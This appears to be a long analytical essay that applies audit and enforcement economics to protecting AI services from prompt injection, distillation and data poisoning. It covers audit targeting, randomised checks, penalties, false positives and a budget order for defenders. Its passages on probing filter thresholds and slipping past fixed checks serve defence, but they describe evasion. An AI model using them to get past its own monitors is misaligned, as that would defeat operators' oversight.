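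Suppose 1,000 risk-neutral taxpayers have incomes spread evenly between zero and $100,000, the tax rate is 30%, and the fine equals the evaded tax. Evasion is no longer profitable once the chance of an audit reaches 50%. The tax authority can carry out 200 audits. If it spreads them over everyone, each person faces a 20% chance of an audit, so they all declare nothing, and audits and fines bring in $6 million of the $15 million owed. If it instead audits half of those who report less than $40,000, the 400 people who earn less than that report truthfully. The other 600 report exactly $40,000, because nobody who reports that amount is audited. The authority then collects $9.6 million with the same 200 audits.

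Everyone the authority audits under the cutoff rule is honest, so the audits never find anything, and an official who looked only at the results would cancel them. Low earners would then have no reason to tell the truth. The rule works only if the authority commits to auditing anyway, and that commitment is hard to keep for the same reason as the promise in Baha's model to replace detectors that still work. If an operator checks every account claiming an educational discount and finds no fraud for a year, the check may be useless or very effective. The operator could find out which by relaxing the check for a random tenth of new accounts and auditing those closely afterwards.

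The cutoff rule also lets the richest taxpayer pay tax on only $40,000 of a $100,000 income. Similarly, an operator that reviewed only accounts with more than 1,000 requests a day would let large attackers avoid review by keeping each account at or below that number.

Later work kept the idea that audits should concentrate on the claims a liar would want to make. Kim Border and Joel Sobel showed in 1987 that the chance of an audit should fall as reported wealth rises, and that the authority should give a rebate to people it audits and finds honest. In 1989 Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png reached similar conclusions for risk-averse people. They also found that even suspicious reports should face only a chance of an audit, because auditing every one is more than is needed to keep people honest. A rebate helps because only honest people can collect it. If a caught liar loses 50 and an honest person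 gains 10, an audit leaves the honest person 60 better off than the liar. An AI operator could give higher usage limits to customers who pass a review, which might also make up for the inconvenience.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) considers people who claim benefits instead of declaring income. Liars want to look more deserving, so audits should focus on the larger claims. Suppose an agency pays benefits of $100, $200 or $300, and a person caught lying loses twice the amount claimed. Someone entitled to $100 has no reason to lie if the agency audits slightly more than a quarter of the $200 claims and a third of the $300 claims. If it audits the $300 claims at that rate but only 10% of the $200 claims, that person will claim $200 and can expect to end up with $160. As with the lender's channels, liars all choose the option with the highest expected payoff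 after allowing for audits.

Das and colleagues also assume that people who are indifferent between lying and honesty choose whichever is worse for the agency. In their example, half of the people are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and anyone caught falsely claiming 2 loses 4. People gain by lying if the agency audits fewer than a quarter of the larger claims. At exactly a quarter, everyone might still lie, and the agency's payoff is 0.25. Just above a quarter, everyone is honest, and the payoff jumps to nearly 1.9. An operator that aims for the exact rate at which attackers should stop therefore risks a large loss to save a few audits, especially since it can only estimate that rate.

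Das and colleagues find that, under certain assumptions, an agency gains no advantage by waiting to see the claims and then adjusting its audit rates. One of these assumptions is that no single person can affect the overall pattern of claims. But their agency already knows which lies are possible and what they are worth, whereas an operator facing new methods of manipulation doesn't, so it needs to respond to what it finds.

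### Targeted and random audits

Tax authorities use statistical predictions to choose whom to audit, and an AI operator can do the same with risk scores from a classifier. In *Optimal Tax Audits Using Predictions*, Caspi, Goldin and colleagues (2024) work out what a tax authority should maximise when it selects audits this way. They count the money an audit recovers, the cost to the authority, the burden on the person audited, and the extra tax other people pay because the risk of an audit has gone up.

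Audits can also change how much tax other people declare, which can change which group is best to audit. Suppose ten more audits of restaurants would recover $50,000 and ten more audits of builders would recover $30,000. If the audits don't affect what other restaurant owners declare but lead other builders to declare another $40,000 of tax in total, the authority should audit the builders. An AI operator that sends reviewers wherever they confirm the most cases makes the same mistake as a tax authority that counts only the money its audits recover.

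Better predictions can justify audits that otherwise wouldn't be worthwhile. Suppose an audit costs 6, and half of a group of accounts would yield 10 while the other half would yield nothing. If the operator can't tell the halves apart, an audit yields 5 on average, so the operator shouldn't audit the group. Information that separates the halves lets the operator audit only the accounts that yield 10, for a net gain of 4 each. Caspi and colleagues show that the value of new information depends on how much of the variation between people it explains.

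When the available information can't distinguish between two returns, the authority can do no better than choose at random. It also makes sense to audit some cases at random even when a risk model predicts that others would yield more, because the model learns from past audits. If it gives a new kind of attack a low score, nobody audits that attack, and no example of it reaches the training data. Random audits are the usual way to find such examples, but they help only if the reviewer can recognise the attack, as the IRS found with offshore accounts.

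Suppose an operator has 20,000 accounts and can review 1,000 a week. Reviewers confirm manipulation in 30% of the accounts that its risk model ranks highest, so moving 100 of those reviews to random accounts means giving up about 30 confirmed cases a week. If a campaign uses 500 accounts that the model rates as low-risk, the random reviews have a 92% chance of including at least one of them each week. If an attacker has only five accounts, the chance is 2.5%. A modest share of random reviews therefore works well for finding large campaigns, provided that reviewers examine whole accounts rather than single requests.

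Random review does little to deter anyone. Each account has a 0.5% chance of being randomly reviewed in a given week, far below any level calculated so far at which an attacker would stop. Random tax audits can deter people who would lose a lot from being caught once. An attacker with disposable accounts loses little when one is caught, so random audits mainly give the operator information.

### Fish inspections in Chile

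The evidence on timing comes from enforcing much simpler rules. Chile bans the sale of hake, a common and badly overfished species, each September while it reproduces. In 2015, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fisheries service to test different ways of enforcing the ban (*Slippery Fish*, 2022).

Fish vendors in Chile travel in groups, called circuits, between outdoor markets on set days of the week. The experiment covered 106 circuits, and inspectors visited 83 of them. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Inspectors visited some circuits on a fixed weekly schedule and others on days that the researchers varied at random. Separately, some circuits received one visit a week and others two. The researchers didn't tell the inspectors about the study, and they sent trained shoppers to ask for hake to find out whether vendors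 were selling it.

Illegal sales fell during September even in circuits without inspections, so the results are the additional fall that inspections caused.

| Type of inspection | Further fall in stalls offering hake | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable schedule | 19.2 points | $4.51 |
| Predictable schedule | 6.0 points | $13.11 |
| Once a week | 16.2 points | $4.13 |
| Twice a week | 7.0 points | $17.79 |

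The advantage of unpredictable visits is unlikely to be due to chance. They cost about 10% more because inspectors had to be available on more days, but they cost far less per fish saved. With a fixed schedule, vendors could sell hake at the market that inspectors never visited. The records fit this explanation, since the same vendor sold more hake on days and in markets without visits. But the fisheries service chose which market to visit within each circuit, so this part of the evidence isn't experimental.

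Vendors also learned how to get through an inspection. Some hid the hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed to have caught it in August, before the ban, which inspectors tended to accept. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits used one of these tactics. Inspections reduced the open sale of fresh hake by 17.8 points, but the reduction falls to 13 points, and is no longer statistically significant, when the hidden and "frozen" fish are included. Counting only the fish on display would have overestimated the programme's success.

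The knowledge also spread to nearby uninspected markets. About 4% of vendors in those within ten kilometres of an inspected market were hiding or "freezing" hake, while nobody did so in markets further away. Other vendors turned to legal business, and under unpredictable inspections they became 6.5 percentage points more likely than vendors in uninspected circuits to offer any given alternative fish.

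Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the results with a model in which vendors learn from each visit how often inspectors come and what they overlook. Suppose selling hake is worth 10 a day, the fine is 100 and hiding the fish in a cooler costs 1. After two visits, a vendor might expect an inspector on 15% of days and expect to hide the fish successfully only 10% of the time. Selling from the cooler then has an expected daily return of 10 − 13.5 − 1 = −4.5, and selling openly has one of −5, so the vendor stops. After six visits, the vendor might expect an inspector on 20% of days but expect to hide the fish successfully 70% of the time. Selling from the cooler now returns 10 − 6 − 1 = 3, so the vendor starts again.

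They conclude that a regulator may do better by holding back some inspections even if inspecting is cheap, because frequent visits help vendors learn to evade them. The evidence for this is much weaker than for unpredictability. The difference between one and two visits a week could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), and in their simulation frequent visits do worse only for a time. There is a limit to how well vendors can learn to hide fish. If inspectors came on 40% of days, a vendor who hid the fish successfully 70% of the time would still lose 3 by selling. Holding back is therefore most plausible for a short campaign, such as a one-month ban. An operator that expects to face the same attackers for years has less reason to do it.

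The researchers also tested letters, flyers and posters that asked consumers not to buy hake in September. The campaign reduced sales by about 13 points at a cost of $4.98 per fish, and vendors in places with only the campaign didn't hide or "freeze" any fish. The Chilean government chose to expand the campaign the following year, partly because vendors might have found more ways around inspections.

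### Drink-driving checks in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan that compared holding drunk-driving checkpoints in one place with moving them around. Local police chiefs named the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some police stations then held all their checkpoints at the best place, and others rotated at random among the three. Each station held one, two or three checkpoints a week. According to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary of the trial by the research centre J-PAL, 123 of the 183 stations in the main phase held checkpoints and the rest served as a comparison. Drivers had hardly ever encountered such checks before the trial.

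Across all the stations with checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25% during the campaign and the three months after it. Almost all of this reduction came from the rotating checkpoints. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston (2019) reported that rotating checkpoints cut night-time accidents by 29% and deaths by 30%, while fixed ones had no significant effect on either. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

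Fixed checkpoints caught slightly fewer drunk drivers after the first two weeks, even though they were always in the best place to catch them, and the number kept falling as the checks continued. Many drivers had apparently found another road. Rotating checkpoints caught about as many as before, but they didn't prevent displacement entirely. Daytime accidents rose in areas with rotating checks, possibly because some people started drinking earlier.

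Rotation isn't always best, however. Banerjee and colleagues used the results to estimate what drivers believed about the police, and then simulated other campaigns. Drivers in Rajasthan didn't expect checks on the quieter roads, and it took time to convince them otherwise, so the best campaign would have lasted 100 days. If drivers had known from experience how the police operated, the police would only have had to show that a crackdown had begun, and the best campaign would have lasted 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the main road. The exact figures depend on the model's details. The 2019 version gave 82 and 21 days, with 75% of checkpoints on the main road in the shorter campaign.

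### What to announce

People can't respond to an audit rate they don't know about. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the institution publishes its audit rates and keeps to them, and point out that hiding the rates weakens deterrence if people underestimate them. For example, an attacker with 50 at stake should stop when the chance of detection reaches 63%, but will carry on at 70% if they think it is 40%. If attackers overestimate the rate, the operator does better not to publish it.

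Duflo and colleagues simulated the effect of the Rajasthan police announcing the start of a campaign against drunk driving. With the beliefs that drivers actually had, the announcement had a moderate effect. When the simulated drivers already had accurate beliefs about how the police ran their campaigns, the announcement ended drunk driving throughout the campaign and afterwards. This suggests that an operator's announcements will have more effect if attackers have learned from earlier ones that the operator follows through.

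There is also a theoretical case for announcing where a crackdown will take place, made by Jan Eeckhout, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd in 2010. Deterrence often requires a minimum chance of detection, and auditing everyone a little may not reach it. Suppose an operator can audit 35% of each of two types of account, but attackers stop only when 63% are audited. Spreading the audits evenly deters nobody. If the operator instead picks one type at random each month, announces the choice and audits 70% of those accounts, it deters all the attackers who use them. The same approach follows from Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model for the long run. Inspectors should be unpredictable if they have enough capacity to deter sales in both markets, and should otherwise concentrate on one.

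The argument depends on how easily attackers can switch account types. If they can open an account of the other type in a few minutes, they can use the announcement to avoid the audits. Announcing audits works better when the types differ in something attackers can't easily change, such as the age of the account.

Publishing the overall audit rate and the consequences of detection can therefore deter people if the rate is high enough, but publishing how the operator selects cases tells them what to avoid. Philippine importers, for example, declared shipments just under the inspection limit. Keeping the rule secret also causes problems, because honest customers can't tell what will get them flagged and outsiders can't check whether the rule is fair. An operator can reduce these problems without publishing the threshold by explaining decisions to the customers they affect and allowing appeals.

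### Automated checks that attackers can test

A filter reads every input, so an operator doesn't have to decide whom to check or when. The advice to hold back inspections therefore fits filters poorly. Inspections in Chile worked mainly by deterring vendors, and a missed visit mattered only if vendors changed their behaviour. A filter also stops the attacks it catches. An operator that switched it off half the time to slow attackers' learning would immediately let half of those attacks through.

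Like the vendors, attackers learn something from each encounter, and they can meet a filter far more often than vendors met inspectors. A vendor might see five visits in a month. If an account limit lies somewhere between 0 and 1,024 requests a day, an attacker who learns the outcome of each test can find it in ten tests by halving the range each time. At a cost of 2 per lost account, the search would cost at most 20. The operator could instead give each account its own limit, chosen at random between 500 and 1,000. Attackers could then learn from tests only that anything under 500 is safe, though some honest customers who send 600 requests would face a review.

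Rotation also applies to checks that take too many resources to run on everything. Suppose an operator has three such checks but can run only one on each account. An attacker whose method gets past one of them will never be caught if the operator always uses that check. If the operator picks one of the three at random, the other two catch the method, so the chance of detection is 67%, just above the stopping point for an attacker with 50 at stake. If the operator could run all three on every account, it would have no reason to rotate, because it would catch the attacker every time.

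An operator can also slow an attacker's learning by delaying its response, so that the attacker can't tell which attempt led to the ban. But a distiller whose account stays open for another week collects another week of answers, so delay is harmful when the attacker benefits quickly. It does much less harm with training data, because a developer can leave suspicious articles out of a collection without telling anyone, and the publisher may never find out.

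## Setting penalties and using measures other than detection

Audits and filters deter attackers only if getting caught has consequences for them. An operator may apply the same penalty, such as closing the account, to every kind of manipulation it finds, but this does the least to deter the methods it seldom catches.

### A penalty that grows with the hiding place

The fine for a false claim is the same on every line of a tax return, but auditors are far more likely to notice it on some lines than on others. Raskolnikov argues in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* that many taxpayers exploit this difference. Lawmakers can't solve the problem by setting heavier fines for the items auditors tend to miss, because a deduction that stands out on one return may go unnoticed among similar ones on another. Raskolnikov proposes an additional penalty equal to a fraction of the legitimate amount on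 the same line.

Suppose two businesses each claim $10,000 of false travel expenses, which saves them $3,000 in tax. The first has $20,000 of genuine travel expenses, and auditors would catch the false claim 30% of the time. The second has $300,000, and auditors would catch it 2% of the time. If a caught business only has to repay the tax with a 20% fine, their expected losses are $1,080 and $72, so cheating pays for both. An extra penalty of half the genuine expenses would be $10,000 for the first business and $150,000 for the second. This would raise their expected losses to $4,080 and $3,072, so cheating would pay for neither. The tax authority doesn't need to know either chance of detection, because the penalty grows with the genuine expenses that make the false claim harder to detect.

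One objection is that the larger business would pay more than $150,000 for evading $3,000 of tax. A court might refuse to impose such a penalty, especially if the claim could have been a bookkeeping mistake. The penalty also depends on a genuine deduction, credit or loss, so it doesn't apply to income that a taxpayer leaves off the return. Raskolnikov expects it to be less effective against outright evasion than against tax avoidance.

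Closing accounts already works a little like this. A reseller that hides distillation among its customers' ordinary requests loses its whole business with the account, and the more ordinary requests it used as cover, the more it loses. Similarly, an assistant that found a planted instruction on one page of a shop's website could ignore the entire site for a month, which would hurt a shop with 500 genuine pages more than a shop with five. But a rival could plant the instruction in a customer review, so the operator would have to find out who wrote it. The approach fails against attackers whose cover is worth nothing to them, such as those who open accounts with false documents and free credits.

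### Small increases and very large ones

A heavier penalty can also push attackers to a subtler method. In the worked example, the detector catches 45% of overt attacks and 5% of subtle ones. With a penalty of 50, the attacker uses the overt method and does 55 units of harm. Once the penalty passes 57.5, the attacker switches to the subtle method and harm rises to 57. Harm stays at that level until the penalty reaches 540, nearly eleven times the original 50, when neither method is worthwhile and the attacker quits.

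Economists have long argued about whether the largest possible fine is best. Becker's reasoning favours it, because a fine costs society almost nothing and lets the state spend less on detection. In 1990 Arun Malik objected that large fines make offenders spend more on hiding. Langlais (2008), in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, extended Malik's model to a case in which offenders' efforts to hide and the state's spending on detection reinforce each other. The largest fine is still best in that case if raising the chance of punishment through more detection provokes more hiding than raising the fine does.

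In the same model, a more repressive policy can lead to fewer arrests and more crimes, yet bring the number of crimes closer to the social ideal. This is possible because the best policy may deter too much, including some offences that do more good than harm. A site owner who plants an instruction to stop AI systems from copying the site may be committing such an offence, but it is hard to say the same of someone who plants a false recommendation.

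Langlais had earlier found that the largest fine is always best when offenders protect their gains instead of trying to avoid detection. A distiller who keeps the model's answers after losing the account is in a similar position. But if an operator can only close accounts, its largest available penalty may fall in the range of the worked example where a higher penalty changes only the offender's method.

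Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) add that tougher punishment can make offences more serious. Offenders respond by hiding better, which lowers their risk, and they may then commit a worse offence. Jensen and colleagues apply the argument to cartels, whose fines have risen a great deal. A cartel that has paid to hide its meetings may raise its prices further.

Evidence on crime suggests that penalties and detection are less interchangeable than the formula implies. Durlauf and Nagin's review found strong evidence that more certain punishment deters people, but little evidence that more severe punishment does. In traffic enforcement, however, Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote's *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (2001) found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when either the fine or the chance of getting caught went up. Drivers with convictions for violent or property crimes ran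 more red lights on average, but they responded to the fine as strongly as other drivers.

The two findings may be compatible. A traffic fine arrives soon after the offence, whereas extra years on a prison sentence begin only after the offender has served the earlier ones. Drivers also have few subtle ways to run a red light. Closing an account is as prompt as a traffic fine, so attackers who value their accounts may well respond to penalties, but unlike drivers, they can often switch to a subtler method.

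### Punishing the cover-up

An operator might try to stop attackers from switching to subtler methods by punishing concealment itself, for example with an extra fine for using a false identity. Sanchirico argues that such a fine discourages hiding but also gives offenders who still hide a reason to cover up the hiding.

In Sanchirico's example, the authorities raise the fine for every kind of cover-up from $400,000 to $1 million. An offender who has already destroyed some evidence could spend another $1,000 on concealing the destruction. This would cut the chance of a fine for the destruction by two percentage points but add a one-point chance of a fine for the concealment. At the old fine, each point is worth $4,000, so the offender gains $8,000, loses $4,000 and is $3,000 better off after paying for the concealment. At the new fine, the offender is $9,000 better off. Sanchirico expects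 that higher fines will usually make concealment more profitable in this way, because offenders wouldn't spend money on it unless it reduced their overall chance of punishment.

The authorities could in theory avoid the problem by punishing each further layer of concealment more heavily than the one beneath it, but investigators can seldom tell the layers apart. Under US sentencing guidelines at the time, the added penalty shrank with each layer. A typical first offender faced about 18 months in prison for obstructing justice, six more months for obstructing the investigation into that obstruction, and effectively nothing for any further layer.

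Sanchirico recommends making concealment less effective instead. Investigators can withhold their notes from the person they are questioning, which makes it harder for that person to keep a false story consistent. They can also offer deals to employees who cooperate, which gives employees a reason to keep copies of documents their company wants to destroy. An operator could similarly offer leniency to intermediaries who hand over records of the distillers they served.

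Sanchirico considers making concealment more expensive a weaker measure, because offenders may respond by spending more on it. Suppose the price of a fraudulent account rises from $2 to $4 and a distiller cuts back from 100 accounts to 70. The distiller now spends $280 instead of $200, and the extra $80 is a waste to society. But an operator cares more about attacks than about the money attackers waste, and 70 accounts are easier to deal with than 100. A tool that links accounts to one another does more, because each additional account then protects the distiller less.

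Tabbach and Nussim (2008), in *Controlling Avoidance*, are more favourable to making it expensive to avoid detection, provided this is done in advance. In their model, a tax or rule that does this reduces avoidance and therefore crime, whereas punishing avoidance afterwards may increase both. They suggest making lawyers and accountants liable for helping offenders avoid detection, because clients would then pay more for that help whether or not they were caught. For AI systems, the equivalents are companies that sell ready-made tools for planting instructions, and services that resell fraudulent accounts. Tool sellers advertise openly, so a regulator could find them more easily than their customers, but account resellers abroad may be as hard to reach as the people who use those accounts to distil models.

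A defender may not want attackers to spend less on hiding. Tabbach (2010), in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, argues that hiding can be socially useful because it burdens offenders at no expense to the state. Suppose the state could deter a fraud either with a prison term that costs taxpayers $60,000, or with a risk of prison that makes the fraud unprofitable once the offender has paid $20,000 to hide it. The second policy deters the same person at less expense. The argument depends on the punishment being costly to society, as prison is. A fine moves money from the offender to the state, so replacing it with spending on concealment saves little. For the same reason, Tabbach finds that the case against the largest possible penalty holds when the state punishes only with fines, but not when it punishes only with prison.

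Account closures are more like prison in this respect. The operator collects nothing from a closure and pays for the review, so it is better off if the burden of concealment deters the attacker beforehand. But this works only if that burden is heavy, and an attacker who can reword a planted instruction with a chatbot in a few seconds bears almost none.

### Ten wrong flags for every right one

Penalties also fall on people who have done nothing wrong, and a large AI service can penalize many of them. Suppose an operator receives one million requests, of which 0.1% are manipulation, and its detector catches 99% of the manipulation but wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate requests. The detector would flag 9,990 legitimate requests along with 990 manipulative ones.

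| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 1,000 | 990 |
| Legitimate | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,980 |

Only 9% of the flags are correct. An operator that automatically penalised every flagged request would punish about ten honest requests for each attack. Even if the false positive rate were cut to 0.1%, half the flags would still be wrong.

The errors also add up over time. If false flags are random, an honest customer who sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of at least one. Closing accounts only after the third flag reduces the chance of a wrongful closure to 8%, but false flags are rarely random. Someone who writes tutorials about prompt injection might set off the detector every day.

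A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. One that confirms 90% of the real attacks and only 1% of the false positives would leave 891 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones, so nine in ten would be right. The operator also needs enough reviewers, because a backlog of flags gives attackers time to redesign their methods. It can match its response to its confidence by ignoring a suspicious line on a web page immediately, which does little harm if the line is innocent, and closing accounts only after the second check.

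### How much to audit and how hard to punish

Because of these mistakes, more auditing can make an institution's decisions worse. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that, if deterrence is worthwhile, welfare is highest at the lowest audit level that deters cheating. Suppose half the applicants are qualified and the other half can pass only by cheating. Passing adds 1 to an applicant's payoff and cheating subtracts 0.2. A cheat who gets caught ends up 8 worse off than one who succeeds. Honest applicants are a fifth as likely as cheats to be flagged, and they face the same penalty when they are.

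| Chance of catching a cheat | What applicants do | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Unqualified applicants cheat | 50% |
| 5% | Unqualified applicants cheat | 52% |
| 10% | Nobody cheats | 99% |
| 50% | Nobody cheats | 95% |
| 70% | Qualified applicants stay away | 50% |

Cheating stops being worthwhile at an audit rate of 10%, where the expected penalty (0.1 × 8 = 0.8) equals what a cheat can gain. Audits beyond that rate deter no one else and only add false accusations. Above 62.5%, qualified applicants find the risk too great and stop applying, much as honest customers leave a service that keeps threatening to ban them.

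Real cheats don't all stop at the same audit rate, so the peak is less sharp in practice. Auditing slightly too much is again safer than auditing too little. In the table's example, auditing at 15% would lower the share of correct decisions only to 98.5%, whereas auditing at 5% would lose nearly all the benefit.

The operator can reach the same deterrence with more detection and a lighter penalty, or with less detection and a heavier one. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers the heaviest penalty it can impose and as little detection as possible. A social planner, who counts everyone's losses, prefers more detection and a lighter penalty. The following figures are for the same applicants as in the previous example, but with different penalties. Doubling the penalty is assumed to quadruple the harm to a wrongly accused person.

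| Chance of catching a cheat | Loss from being caught | Cost to the firm | Harm to the wrongly accused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 8 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

All three policies deter cheating. The firm chooses the bottom row because it pays for fewer audits and wrongly rejects fewer applicants. The planner chooses the middle row because moving to the bottom one would halve the number of false accusations but make each four times as harmful.

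If cheating became twice as profitable, the planner would double detection to 40% and leave the penalty at 4. In this model, the best penalty depends on how often audits accuse innocent people and how much that hurts them, not on how much cheats stand to gain. Baha also found that above a certain penalty, increasing detection can be better than increasing severity, but there the reason is that the defender learns more from frequent detections.

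AI operators have much the same incentives as the firm, since a wrongly banned customer bears most of the loss. An operator could correct for this by compensating customers who win an appeal, so that it bears part of the loss itself. A regulator could also require this compensation. The advice also assumes that the operator can increase detection. An operator that can't has to choose between heavier penalties and measures other than detection.

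### Making attacks worth less

In the worked example, the subtle method stops being profitable if its preparation cost rises from 30 to 55, even though the detector still catches it only 5% of the time. An operator can raise this cost without identifying any attackers, for example by giving new accounts low usage limits for their first two months. This might annoy an honest customer with one account, but a distiller would have to keep thousands of accounts in reserve.

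Reducing the gain from a successful attack works even more broadly, because it affects both overt and subtle methods. An attacker whose gains fall by half becomes like the small attackers in the worked example, who quit without switching to subtler methods. A shopping assistant could reduce the gain from a planted recommendation by comparing several independent sources before recommending anything. A developer could limit how much any one customer can extract on one narrow subject.

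These measures can hurt honest people too, as when a lender gives less weight to an asset figure because some applicants invent it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti provide a useful test for whether to audit such information or drop it. The benefit of auditing can't exceed the gap between the best possible decisions and those the institution could make without any information that people can fake. If a lender would get 97% of its decisions right without self-reported assets, even perfect audits could raise its accuracy by at most three percentage points. If it would get only 70% right, auditing may help much more.

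Operators can also make the AI system less responsive to planted content. For example, giving it web pages with their structure intact instead of as plain text may have helped in the summarising trials. Limiting what the system can do is a firmer measure. If an assistant can't send email while it is reading outside documents, no wording will make it leak information that way, but it also can't send the emails its user wants.

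Repairs to the model are more valuable if they cover a whole family of attacks. Majumdar and Chavan compare two ways of fixing the same weaknesses when testers try one random attack each round. If there are 1,000 possible attacks and each repair covers only one, fixing all the weaknesses takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair covers a family, it takes about 29 rounds.

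Both figures assume that a repair works and stays in place, but a later update can undo it. Majumdar and Chavan recommend adding every confirmed attack to a test collection and running the whole collection against each new version. The collection should also contain harmless inputs that the system must accept, since otherwise a filter could pass by blocking everything. Even then, longer conversations and new tools keep making new attacks possible, so a defender who eventually fixes every attack may never have them all fixed at once.

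### Repairing damage sooner

In Majumdar and Chavan's October 2026 model, the attacker gives up once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by the defender's repair rate reaches a threshold. Investing in both is usually cheaper than relying on one. In their numerical example, both rates start at 1, the threshold is 6.67, and each extra unit costs 0.6 for discovery and 1.2 for repair.

If the repair rate stays at 1, discovery has to rise to 6.67, which costs 5.67 × 0.6 = 3.40. If the defender invests in both, the cheapest combination is a discovery rate of 3.65 and a repair rate of 1.83, which costs 1.59 for discovery and 0.99 for repair, or 2.58 in total. Repair costs twice as much per unit as discovery, but it is worth buying because raising it from 1 to 2 halves the discovery rate the defender needs. Majumdar and Chavan chose the numbers for illustration, so the saving of about a quarter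 does not predict the saving in any real system.

Sometimes it isn't worth paying to deter the attacker. When attacks cost the attacker about a fifth as much as in the example above, the threshold rises to 32, and the defender does best to spend only on repair. The average time that each weakness leaves the system compromised is then 0.30, compared with 0.79 for a defender who can improve only discovery, and the total of spending and losses is 4.10 instead of 6.57.

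When attacks are somewhat more expensive, the attacker succeeds 58% of the time whether or not the defender invests in faster repair, but the investment reduces the average time compromised from 0.58 to 0.25. An operator that counted only incidents would miss this benefit.

Quick repair is most useful when the attacker's gain builds up over time. A company that plants a note in an assistant's memory profits for as long as the note stays there. If the assistant deleted unconfirmed notes after a week, it would remove most of the value of a note that might otherwise last a year, even if nobody recognised the note as manipulation. Quick repair does less against distillers, who keep the answers they have already collected. Corrupted training data falls in between, because the developer can remove the articles but may have to retrain the model to remove their effect.

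### An order of decisions

A defender with a fixed budget should start with measures that work against any method, because attackers can't avoid them by switching methods. Detection and penalties should come later, because how well they work depends on how attackers respond.

1. Reduce what an attack can gain. Close channels that few users need, restrict what the system can do while it handles outside content, and limit how much one source or customer can affect. The operator should loosen a restriction if honest users lose more from it than attackers do, which a trial on a random share of users can show.

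2. Speed up repair wherever the attacker's gain builds up over time. If past incidents show that most of the harm happened within the first hour, or that nobody could reverse it, the money should go into prevention.

3. Set aside a small, fixed part of the budget for measuring what detection misses, using planted attacks, independent testers and a few random deep audits. This part should grow if flags fall while complaints or losses stay the same. It can shrink if well-funded testers repeatedly fail to find a way in.

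4. Buy detection for all the methods that the same attackers could use, beginning with the one that is cheapest for them after allowing for the risk of detection. If testers can prepare a subtle method in an afternoon, the operator should work on recognising that method before it improves detection of the overt one. If the attackers are mostly people who copy well-known instructions, an ordinary filter may be enough.

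5. Measure false positives before attaching any penalty to a flag. If customers win a large share of their appeals, the operator should reduce the penalty or add a second check. It should do the same if honest customers begin to leave.

6. Reserve penalties for attackers who have something to lose, and make them larger when the attacker has used more legitimate activity as cover. If banned attackers return within a day under new names, heavier bans are pointless, and the operator should make accounts harder to replace. A large increase in the penalty makes sense only if it would also make the subtle method unprofitable.

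7. Stop spending when the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm, even if some manipulation remains. The operator should go back to the first step if someone starts selling a tool that makes concealment cheaper, or if the system gains an ability that makes it a more valuable target.
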